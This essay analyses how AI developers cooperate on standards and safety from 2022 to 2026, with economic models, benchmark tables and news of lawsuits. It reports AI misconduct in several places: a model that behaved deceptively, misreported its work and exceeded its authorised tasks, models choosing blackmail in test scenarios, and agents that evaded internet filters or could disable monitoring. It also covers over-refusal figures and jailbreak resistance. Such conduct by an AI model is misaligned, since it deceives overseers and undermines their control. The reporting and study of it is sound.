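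Anthropic used an AI system built on Claude to stage conversations with each model, and another to score them. The scores for helping with harmful requests came from about 1,000 conversations plus 250 longer ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with dangerous requests than o3 or the Claude models. But o3 refused requests it should have helped with in about 4 per cent of the extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. In a separate set of fictional situations meant to tempt a model into misconduct, o3 used blackmail in 9 per cent of trials and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic had altered those scenarios for the two OpenAI models, so their figures can't be compared directly with those for other models.

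OpenAI's findings were mixed too. In a test of whether a model would keep a password secret from a user trying to extract it, o3 and both Claude models scored perfectly. In tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario they did about as well as o3 after OpenAI corrected errors in its automatic scoring.

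Both companies warned against treating the results as a precise ranking, which was reasonable because each knew its own models far better than the other's. The exercise still went further than any previous public cooperation between rivals. Each company let the other publish unflattering examples of its models' behaviour. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own models, where "aligned" means roughly that a model acts as its developers intend. Its willingness to publish that finding suggests that it did not see safety only as a selling point.

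The exchange was otherwise modest. Neither company gave the other an unreleased model or details of how it trained one. Each could have learned much of what it published as a paying customer, if the other's terms of use and safety filters had allowed it. The agreement provided permission, looser filters and a promise to publish, none of which revealed much secret information.

Part of the difficulty was technical incompatibility. Anthropic ran most of its tests with software built for Claude, which put requests to use tools into ordinary text, while OpenAI's models were set up for OpenAI's own function-calling format. This mismatch almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6 per cent of all conversations. Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools worked poorly with the interface that o3-pro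 required. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run but wrote that standardised testing software would make another round easier. Common interfaces can therefore make some safety cooperation easier, even if MCP did not help with these tests.

Bowman and colleagues were happy to have taken part but expected such coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because it takes a lot of organisation and often expertise in another developer's models. They thought it would be easier to release more tests openly, as Anthropic was already doing with some of its own, so that other developers could run them. Like the release of MCP, this approach needs no negotiation between rivals. It works for tests because a test reveals little about the model it was written for, whereas a new finding about that model can reveal a lot.

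### A paper that bound no company

The third case involved researchers more than the companies that employed them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that developers should protect their ability to read a model's reasoning. A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it acts or gives its final answer. A second automated system can read that text and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. The researchers considered such monitoring a useful but imperfect addition to other safety methods, and warned that changes in how companies build and train models could make the text less informative.

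The paper has 41 authors. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and one each at Meta and Amazon. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. But the two lead authors worked outside the large AI companies. Tomek Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mikita Balesni was at Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. They stated that the paper represented its authors' views and not necessarily those of their institutions.

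Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard ways to measure how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results in the documents that accompany new models, and consider those results when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. For example, if the reasoning became harder to monitor during training, a company might go back to an earlier version of the model. They also wrote that a company might accept slightly worse monitoring if the change that caused it made the model much better behaved.

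Like a technical standard, a common measurement would take little effort to adopt and would reveal little. The third request could put a developer at a disadvantage. If a new design makes models faster or more capable but leaves no readable reasoning, a developer that rejects it on safety grounds may fall behind one that doesn't, so it would want some assurance about its rivals first. Twenty-four employees writing for themselves can't provide that assurance, but the paper could still influence their companies, because some of the signatories help decide what those companies build. Six months later, in January 2026, the FMF published its own brief on the subject, which at least moved the topic from individual researchers to a body that the companies fund.

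### The 2025 cases compared

The table applies the five measures of cooperation to MCP and the three safety cases.

| | MCP | FMF agreement | Mutual testing | Paper on monitoring reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from proposal to use by a rival | 4 months, for OpenAI | 20 months to signature; at most 31 to the first exchange under it | Date of proposal not public; under 3 months from first tests to publication | No joint adoption by companies |
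| Competing developers involved | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI by May 2025 | 6 | 2 | Staff of 5, but no company as a party |
| What each gives up or reveals | Engineering time and some control over its product | Confidential findings, if it chooses to share them | Some safety filters, and control over what a rival publishes about its models | Researchers' time |
| Can outsiders check? | Yes, by connecting to the product | No | Partly, through the two reports | Only if developers publish their measurements |
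| Withdrawal | Allowed, but customers lose their tools | A member can stop sharing without outsiders noticing | One-off exercise | No commitment to withdraw from |

The first row is a little unfair to the FMF. Anthropic released MCP as a working product, and the four months exclude the time its engineers spent designing it. The FMF's founders announced only an intention in July 2023. If the count starts when the FMF began working with the companies' experts and lawyers, it took about a year to reach a signature, still three times as long as OpenAI took to adopt MCP.

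Total membership can also mislead, because the gap between MCP's foundation and the FMF is small among frontier developers. In 2025 the FMF even had an advantage, because Meta had signed its agreement but was not a founding member of MCP's foundation. By October 2026 MCP's foundation had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), against six in the FMF, but the newcomers that autumn included a Canadian bank and the Gates Foundation, which don't compete to train frontier models.

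Rivals can evidently cooperate quickly on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results in less time than OpenAI had taken to adopt MCP. The exercise involved only two companies and models already on sale, and neither company took on any obligation lasting beyond the summer. The slowest of the three safety efforts was the only one designed for sharing confidential findings between competitors.

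The complementarity explanation does not easily account for this delay. Much of what the FMF agreement covers, such as defences against jailbreaks and theft, has commercial value, so the companies should have signed quickly. The risk of revealing secrets, or the legal risk of competitors exchanging them, explains the delay better. The year of work with lawyers fits both, since the lawyers had to protect the members' intellectual property and keep the members within antitrust law.

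## What safety work is worth to the firm that does it, 2022 to 2026

The complementarity explanation assumes that most safety research has little commercial value. The best-known evidence against that assumption is an experiment OpenAI published in 2022.

### A small model that people preferred

OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 to predict the next word of internet text, and the model often ignored what users asked for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues tried to correct this with human judgements in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second system, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, OpenAI had the language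 model answer about 31,000 more prompts and adjusted it to score higher with the reward model. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

The contractors compared the models on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training. They preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. In tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information in the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time and GPT-3 41 per cent.

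The last step of training InstructGPT used less than 2 per cent of the computing needed to train GPT-3, though this comparison excludes contractors' wages. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers gave its models.

But InstructGPT followed users' instructions even when they asked for something harmful. When the prompt requested respectful language, it produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt requested toxic text, InstructGPT's answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's. The experiment shows that customers value a model that follows instructions, but it did not test whether they would pay to protect other people.

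### The alignment tax

Developers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance a model loses when they make it better behaved. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) measured the effect of a prompt that told models to be helpful, honest and harmless. On one set of tests, smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On another test, models of every size did slightly worse with it.

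InstructGPT also had an alignment tax, doing worse than GPT-3 on some reading-comprehension tests and at translating French into English. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step of training. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax, and that such a tax gives people a reason to use more capable but unaligned models.

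The problem came back with reasoning models. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that teaching a model to reason made it less safe, and that further training on safety data made it safer again but lowered its accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Of the two data sets tried, the one that restored more safety also lowered accuracy more. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) defined the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance between the start and end of safety training, and proposed a training method meant to avoid it.

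A company that pays the tax alone also falls behind its rival. In the two-firm market used earlier, both firms start with a maximum margin of 60 and earn 400. Suppose safety training lowers a firm's margin by 3. If only one firm does it, that firm earns 324 and its rival 441. If both do it, each earns 361. The training costs a firm 76 when it acts alone and 39 when both act together. A company willing to give up 50 for a safer model would accept a rule that bound both firms, but it would not do the training alone. It would also want to inspect its rival, because the rival could raise its earnings from 361 to 441 by secretly breaking the rule.

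### Safety scores and general ability

If models became safer just by becoming more capable, companies would do most safety work in the course of improving their products. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how far safety scores rise with general ability. They used a standard statistical method to combine the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into a single ability score for each model. This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by ability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

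| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts, a task used in research on scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people like in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike in decisions such as loan approvals | 0.33 |
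| Human jailbreaks | It resists jailbreaks that people have written | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

The ability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the first four safety benchmarks look much like more tests of ability. Ren and colleagues put around half of safety benchmarks in this group. They worried that a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing.

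Their results are less useful for judging what safety work is worth to customers. A high correlation means that a developer gets the improvement anyway as its models become more capable, while a low or negative one means that the improvement takes separate effort. Customers may still want an improvement that takes separate effort. For example, a bank wants a chatbot that resists jailbreaks, even though more capable models in this sample resisted them slightly less well.

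For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on ethics and bias benchmarks tended to correlate more closely with the models' ability than with each other, which supports the earlier finding. But on privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models generally scored worse. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a company that blocks misuse may annoy its existing customers.

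Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models with more general knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they were also more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with safe behaviour). General knowledge had almost no relation to whether models resisted jailbreaks (0.08). When the researchers expanded the sample to about 40 models, the correlation with safe behaviour in the fictional scenarios changed to −0.16, and the correlation with jailbreak resistance changed to 0.34. They described their analysis as exploratory, and because the results vary so much with the choice of models, they show at most that general knowledge has no consistent link to these two safety measures.

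*PropensityBench* (2025) comes closer to measuring what users value. It compared models' inclination towards dangerous behaviour, in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, with their ratings on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation between user ratings and safety was only about 0.10. Ren and colleagues had treated the same leaderboard as a test of alignment. So alignment in the sense of pleasing users is a large part of product quality, but users' votes are almost unrelated to whether a model is dangerous. However, a person comparing two short answers has little reason to care about that danger, and less reason than a company that gives an agent access to its accounts.

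### When safety failures delayed products

By 2026 developers were selling agents that carried out long tasks with little supervision. An agent that exceeds its instructions can be dangerous and is also a defective product. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off".

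According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had also become less likely to give up when a task got hard. This would have made it more useful to customers, but OpenAI still didn't release it.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at a bad time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* noted that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the same day, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models after an agent got around internet filters and contacted a public chatbot. A pause delays future products while the company keeps paying for staff and computers. OpenAI planned to train the shelved model further, so it lost time but not its whole investment.

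These events don't prove that customers demanded better alignment. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June and was asking a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI's managers may have worried more about the court than about customers, or they may have thought the model was unsafe.

California added a larger legal threat on 16 November when it sued OpenAI. The state alleged that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that this led to the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). It claimed that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly through misleading statements about safety, and that the company's conduct was a public nuisance (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).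 No court had ruled on either legal claim.

The state asked for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It cited more than 80 occasions when OpenAI said it had lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But the state also wanted a court to make the company change how it operates and give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct, either of which could cost far more than the penalties.

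In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman objected that the lawsuit singled out his company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to its published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. But the state used some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it. The complaint mentioned OpenAI's October report that internal agents could disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. The count of 80 incidents also came from OpenAI. A company lawyer might well conclude that a candid warning to a rival could become evidence too, as the Frontier Model Forum had feared.

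At least eight states had also sued OpenAI over harm they said ChatGPT had done to children and adults. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentioned another lawsuit, in which British Columbia alleged that OpenAI had failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a mass school shooting.

A few days before California's filing, the campaign group Public Citizen and other non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX together. They wanted the companies to suspend further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian report that relied on the American outlet MediaPost. If that suit succeeded, all four developers would suffer from a loss of confidence that one of them had done much to cause.

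### Four types of safety work

Whether safety work has commercial value depends on the harm it prevents. Reliability work makes a model follow instructions and report honestly on what it has done. Work against misuse stops people from using the model to hurt others. Tests for dangerous capabilities show whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a weapon. Loss-of-control work keeps a model within the limits its developer sets and detects when it exceeds them.

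These types overlap, because the same fault may lead an agent to email a customer's whole address book or to break out of a test environment, and the same training may correct both. The table's answers are judgements based mainly on benchmark results and what failures have cost, which are indirect evidence of what customers would pay.

| Safety work | Do customers pay for it? | Does sharing it help a rival compete? | Does a rival's failure hurt the firm? | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
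|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a product reliable | Yes | Yes, considerably | Rarely, since the rival's customers may switch to the firm | OpenAI shelved a model that overstepped its tasks and misreported its work (Rai) |
| Blocking misuse | Partly, since they want protection from attackers but dislike needless refusals | Somewhat | Sometimes, especially if the same attack works on both models | Models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones (Desai and colleagues); eight states sued over ChatGPT harms (Associated Press) |
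| Measuring dangerous capabilities | Rarely | Little if the firm shares a test, more if it shares results for an unreleased model | Yes, if the rival misses a danger and a disaster follows | Frontier Model Forum members developed shared test questions on dual-use topics |
| Preventing loss of control | Increasingly, when they buy agents | Yes, if it makes the rival's agents fit to sell | Yes, if courts or regulators restrict the whole industry | User ratings barely track safety (*PropensityBench*); OpenAI paused training (Asianet Newsable); non-profits sued four developers together (Sostav) |

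The premise that safety work mostly doesn't raise product value is most accurate for measuring dangerous capabilities. A shop that buys a customer-service chatbot gains nothing from knowing whether the model could help a virologist. The premise is false for reliability work, and already was in 2022. The value of loss-of-control work seems to have changed most. Customers had little reason to pay for it when a chatbot only answered questions, but they do have a reason when an agent can spend their money or delete their files.

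### An advantage worth keeping

If good alignment decides whether a company can sell a model, alignment research is a complement to that company's product. The economics then suggests less sharing, although the complementarity explanation would seem to predict more.

Under the earlier sharing rule, a firm should keep a technology to itself if the technology is worth as much to it whether or not its rival has it. A training method that stops agents from exceeding their instructions is one example. Suppose the method raises the maximum margin of any firm that uses it from 60 to 65. Its owner earns about 544 by keeping it and about 469 by sharing it. Both are more than the 400 it earned before, but the owner earns about 75 less if it shares.

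The advantage of secrecy is even larger if nobody will buy a model without the method. If the firm shares it, the two rivals compete as before and each earns 400, but if the firm keeps it, it becomes the only seller, at least for a while, and earns 900. So the more important alignment becomes to customers, the more a company may gain by keeping its methods secret. The complementarity explanation therefore needs to be narrower. It can explain why rivals readily share work that becomes more valuable to its owner when a competitor uses it, but not why they would share work that only improves the owner's product.

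Fear of a rival's accident could still outweigh the loss from sharing. In the example, the owner should give the method away if doing so would prevent more than 75 of expected harm to itself from the rival's failures. The events of 2026 raised both the commercial value of such methods and the likely harm from an accident. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether courts and customers blame the company responsible or the whole industry. California and Florida sued only OpenAI, and that would leave its rivals unharmed or even better off. The non-profits' case against four developers suggests that blame could spread more widely, but it is a single unproven case that asks for an unusually sweeping remedy.

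Customers might also judge AI agents as a group. If one agent stole data and insurers then refused to cover any agents, better control of every company's agents would bring in new buyers. Sharing would then increase each firm's gain, much as a common tool format does. But the shared gain must be more than twice the private one, so if a method is worth 5 to a firm alone, the shared gain would have to exceed 10.

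Companies sometimes publish their best methods. OpenAI published InstructGPT's training steps, the size of its data sets and the amount of computing it used, although the method had made its product much better. Under the sharing rule, OpenAI had no commercial reason to do this. Its researchers may have wanted recognition, and the method built on published work that rivals could already read. The method might not have stayed secret for long either, since one of the paper's contributors, Amanda Askell, had moved to Anthropic by the time it appeared. When researchers move to rivals, secrets don't last as long, so a company loses less by publishing.

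OpenAI found a way to reveal much more without giving the information to competitors. It announced agreements with the independent evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in the week of California's lawsuit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, depending on the assessment, the evaluators could see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, and talk to the researchers responsible. None of the evaluators sells a competing frontier model. OpenAI linked the arrangement to its commitments under a White House accord, so it may not have offered such access unprompted. Rivals will receive only what the evaluators publish, which may include some of what Goodfire learns from studying models during training.

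## The standards foundation in 2026, and the interfaces firms keep to themselves

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators look at unfinished models that it was unlikely to show a competitor. Less than a month earlier, it had given one of its technical formats to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), whose governing board includes Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The AAIF, which holds MCP, had by then grown from three projects to ten.

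### Who joined

| Date | Members | New members announced |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | 49 | |
| 24 February 2026 | 146 | 97 |
| 18 May 2026 | 190 | 43 |
| 13 August 2026 | 247 | 57 |
| 22 October 2026 | 305 | 58 or 60 |

The February intake was the largest, with 18 Gold and 79 Silver members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Membership then grew by roughly 45 to 60 organisations a quarter.

The Agentic AI Foundation's membership grew about sixfold, though the published counts differ slightly. The 43 newcomers in the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) would have brought the total to 189, but TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations* (2026) reports 190. In October the Agentic AI Foundation claimed 60 new members in its summary but listed 58. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge*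 (2026) points out that 58 fits the total of 305, because the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) had counted 247 in August. The total would also fit if 60 had joined and two had left.

AAIF membership is a poor guide to which companies use MCP, because a company can build on MCP without joining and can join without building anything. Existing Linux Foundation members pay $200,000 a year for Gold membership, according to EconoTimes, while eligible Associate members pay nothing. Eighteen of the 58 organisations on the October list were Associates, among them Mozilla and the American standards agency NIST.

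Two Chinese companies that offer their own models have joined the foundation. Alibaba, which trains the Qwen models, became a Gold member in August, and Ant Group followed in October. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), by contrast, had only US-based members when it last listed them in May. But its members exchange findings that bear on national security, which American companies would find awkward to share with Chinese ones whatever the commercial incentives.

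### Agents that hand work to each other

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents pass tasks to each other, became an AAIF project on 17 August 2026. For example, a company's purchasing agent can use A2A to get a delivery date from a supplier's agent. The supplier's agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. The purchasing agent reads the card, sends a task and receives the result, even if the two companies built their agents with different software.

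Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains that the A2A protocol came to the AAIF in August from elsewhere in the Linux Foundation, to which Google had donated it in 2025. Google therefore gave up less in August than the news suggested. IBM had also merged a competing protocol into A2A by then, so the industry had already avoided one split before the AAIF was involved.

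The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) claims that more than 150 organisations support A2A and gives some examples of its use. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant, Celia, with the agents inside other companies' apps. Google, Microsoft and Amazon support it in their cloud services.

Cloud companies have good reason to support a protocol like A2A because they charge for computing whichever company's agent does the work. A developer that mainly sells its own agents has more mixed incentives. A2A would let its agent call on a specialist agent from another company, but it would also let customers replace part of its product with that specialist. The August announcement does not list OpenAI or Anthropic among A2A's users. Their absence isn't evidence that they refused, but it makes A2A a weaker example of cooperation between frontier developers than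 MCP.

### Four more projects in October

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) added four projects on 22 October. They joined MCP, A2A, AGENTS.md, goose, Agent Router and agentgateway, which controls traffic between agents and the systems they use. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) reported that all four new projects had already been public for some time.

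| Project | Contributor | What it standardises | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Skills | Anthropic | Folders of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task | December 2025, as an open standard |
| Open Responses | OpenAI | Requests to a model and the model's replies | January 2026 |
| OpenEnv | Hugging Face | Practice environments for training and testing agents | October 2025 |
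| OpenSandbox | Alibaba | Isolated spaces in which an agent can run code | December 2025 |

Open Responses is the most surprising of these. It builds on OpenAI's Responses API, the company's newer format for sending requests to its models. Programmers describe a request once, including any tools the model may use, and can send it to different companies' models with little translation. The specification also covers streaming, in which a model sends its answer in pieces as it produces them. Masiero described it in *Open Responses* as an alternative to the chaos of adapters that programmers otherwise write.

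Open Responses is close to the written specification Willison had wanted from the foundation, but it follows OpenAI's newer format rather than the older chat format.

MCP connects a model to things its developer doesn't sell. Open Responses covers the connection between customers and the model itself, where customers who can switch more easily may buy from a competitor instead. OpenAI offered its own newer design as the standard, although the economic theory predicts that a leader will resist one. It may have done so because it had little left to protect. Google, xAI and Mistral AI had long accepted requests in OpenAI's older format, so customers could already switch fairly easily. Basing the standard on OpenAI's design also leaves most of the rewriting to others.

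The donation also leaves customers some reasons to stay with OpenAI. A customer that relies on OpenAI to store its conversations or run web searches for its models can't move those services just by changing where it sends its requests. The donation doesn't mean that rivals have adopted the new format, and the October announcement gives no example of another frontier developer that accepts requests in it.

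### Reading a rival's files

OpenAI copied Anthropic's Agent Skills format in about two months, half the time it took to adopt MCP, and before Anthropic had published the format as an open standard. A skill is a folder that holds a file called SKILL.md and any templates or scripts the agent needs. The file might explain how a company formats its invoices. The agent opens the folder only when a task calls for it. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and by December a developer, Elias Judin, had found folders in OpenAI's software that used the same file names and layout, VentureBeat reported.

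Anthropic now claims more than 70 compatible products and about a million public skills and 280 million installations, according to IT之家's *AI 智能体的“说明书”转为社区共治*. Anthropic gave the AAIF the specification, name, logo and web domain. The installation count has the same weakness as MCP's download count, since one program can install the same skill many times.

Anthropic's Claude Code still looked for its own CLAUDE.md file rather than OpenAI's AGENTS.md when the AAIF began. One reason may be that instruction files matter less than skills. A skill written for Claude makes ChatGPT more useful at once, whereas a capable coding agent can usually work out how to build a program without an instruction file. A firm can therefore ignore such a format for a long time with little harm to itself or its customers.

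### The July 2026 version of MCP

The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 dropped the opening exchange in which client and server agreed on a version and exchanged lists of their capabilities. The old arrangement had caused trouble for large services, which run many copies of a server and use a load balancer to spread requests among them. If one copy had opened a session with a user's application and the next request went to another copy, the second copy might have no record of the session, and the request would fail.

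In the new version, every request carries the protocol version, the application's name and a list of the features the application supports, so any copy of the server can answer it without a record of earlier requests. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls this design "stateless" and explains that operators can now add or replace copies of a server without keeping them all synchronized. An application can query a server directly to find out what it offers.

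The specification also set out how to add features to MCP as optional extensions, each with its own version number. MCP Apps, the extension for forms and dashboards that OpenAI and Anthropic developed together, is now one of these. Developers can keep a server simple by ignoring extensions they don't need. But two products can both support MCP while one lacks an extension that the other relies on. A company could follow the standard for ordinary tools and omit any extension that would help customers leave. Compatibility is now more a matter of degree, so it is a little harder for outsiders to check.

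The new version was incompatible with the old one, so companies had to rewrite working software to adopt it. Adopting it was a better test of their commitment than the first adoption in 2025, when Anthropic had supplied most of the code. The largest companies also had the most to gain, because they run the most copies of their servers.

### Competing ways to pay

Agents that buy things need a format for placing an order and a way to prove that the customer agreed to pay. OpenAI developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol with the payments company Stripe and used it for a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, receiving a fee on each completed sale. OpenAI counts this protocol among its contributions to open infrastructure. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, also in September 2025. Google Cloud and PayPal use it together with A2A. The shopper's and merchant's agents exchange messages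 about products and prices over A2A, and the payments protocol handles the customer's authorisation.

The two protocols overlapped only partly, because OpenAI's dealt with the checkout and Google's with proof of consent. Google began competing more directly with OpenAI in January 2026 with its Universal Commerce Protocol, which covers the checkout, as OpenAI's does. None of the three protocols was among the AAIF's ten projects in October, even though Stripe had joined the foundation in May and Visa in August.

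OpenAI and Google both publish their formats for anyone to use, although the theory predicted trouble here because this interface earns money. They are competing over whose format merchants will adopt, as in the battles that Besen and Farrell described. OpenAI's commission doesn't depend on winning, because OpenAI charges it under its contracts with merchants and could go on charging it if every order arrived in Google's format.

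A firm may gain more from its relationships with merchants than from the protocol itself. If shops support only OpenAI's protocol, the maker of a smaller chatbot has nothing to sell until it adopts that protocol or persuades the shops to add another. Google already receives product listings from many merchants and may not want to rebuild those relationships around a competitor's design. This may explain the split, but payments are also a young and heavily regulated field in which banks and card companies have their own preferences. IBM and Google had competing agent protocols for a few months before they merged them, and the same could happen here.

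Assistants' memories fit the theory better. Users have a strong reason not to switch from an assistant that has learned about them, and none of the AAIF's ten projects covers a common way to store or move those memories.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Besides withholding a format, a firm can refuse to sell its models to another company, as OpenAI nearly did with Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI models from several companies. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February 2026, agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in stock. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and similar products. SpaceX was also training a model jointly with Cursor. Once the purchase closed on 14 August, OpenAI was supplying its models to a direct rival.

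Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop providing its models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models in the meantime. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel only within a limited time after a change of owner.

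IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) also saw a competitive motive, since the withdrawal would weaken a competitor to Codex. European law offered Cursor's users little help. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) noted that the rules on switching cloud services protect only customers who choose to leave a provider.

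A supplier in this position has to weigh the revenue it would lose by cutting off a rival against the revenue it would gain from customers who switch. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI earns 10 from each customer who uses its models in Cursor and 30 from each who uses Codex. If it stops supplying Cursor, it loses 10 on each of those Cursor customers and gains 30 on each one who moves to Codex, so it profits only if more than a third of them move.

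Anthropic made that less likely. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, it said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to a report carried by Euronext. Programmers who liked Cursor could stay and use Claude instead. They could also have kept using OpenAI's models there by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access keys. That would have preserved some of OpenAI's revenue but given people less reason to try Codex.

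OpenAI let the November deadline pass without cutting access. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds its most capable model, Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the agreement includes stronger protections covering how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The outputs matter because a developer can train its own model on a competitor's answers.

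The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams without describing it, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed either. OpenAI dropped the planned cutoff once it had obtained stricter terms, which is consistent with its stated concern about them.

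An interoperability standard would not have settled this dispute, because Cursor already knew how to send requests to OpenAI's models, and a common format doesn't oblige a supplier to answer them. A standard does weaken a supplier's threat to refuse service, because the customer can switch to another supplier's models more easily.

Anthropic has limited access to its models too. In June 2025 it cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude, when OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf, a coding tool. That August it withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, but said it would still allow benchmarking and safety evaluation. The two companies published their tests of each other's models the same month. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped outside coding tools from running on its flat-fee Claude subscriptions. Those tools could still pay per use, but that costs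 heavy users far more, so the cheapest way to use Claude for coding was inside Anthropic's own product.

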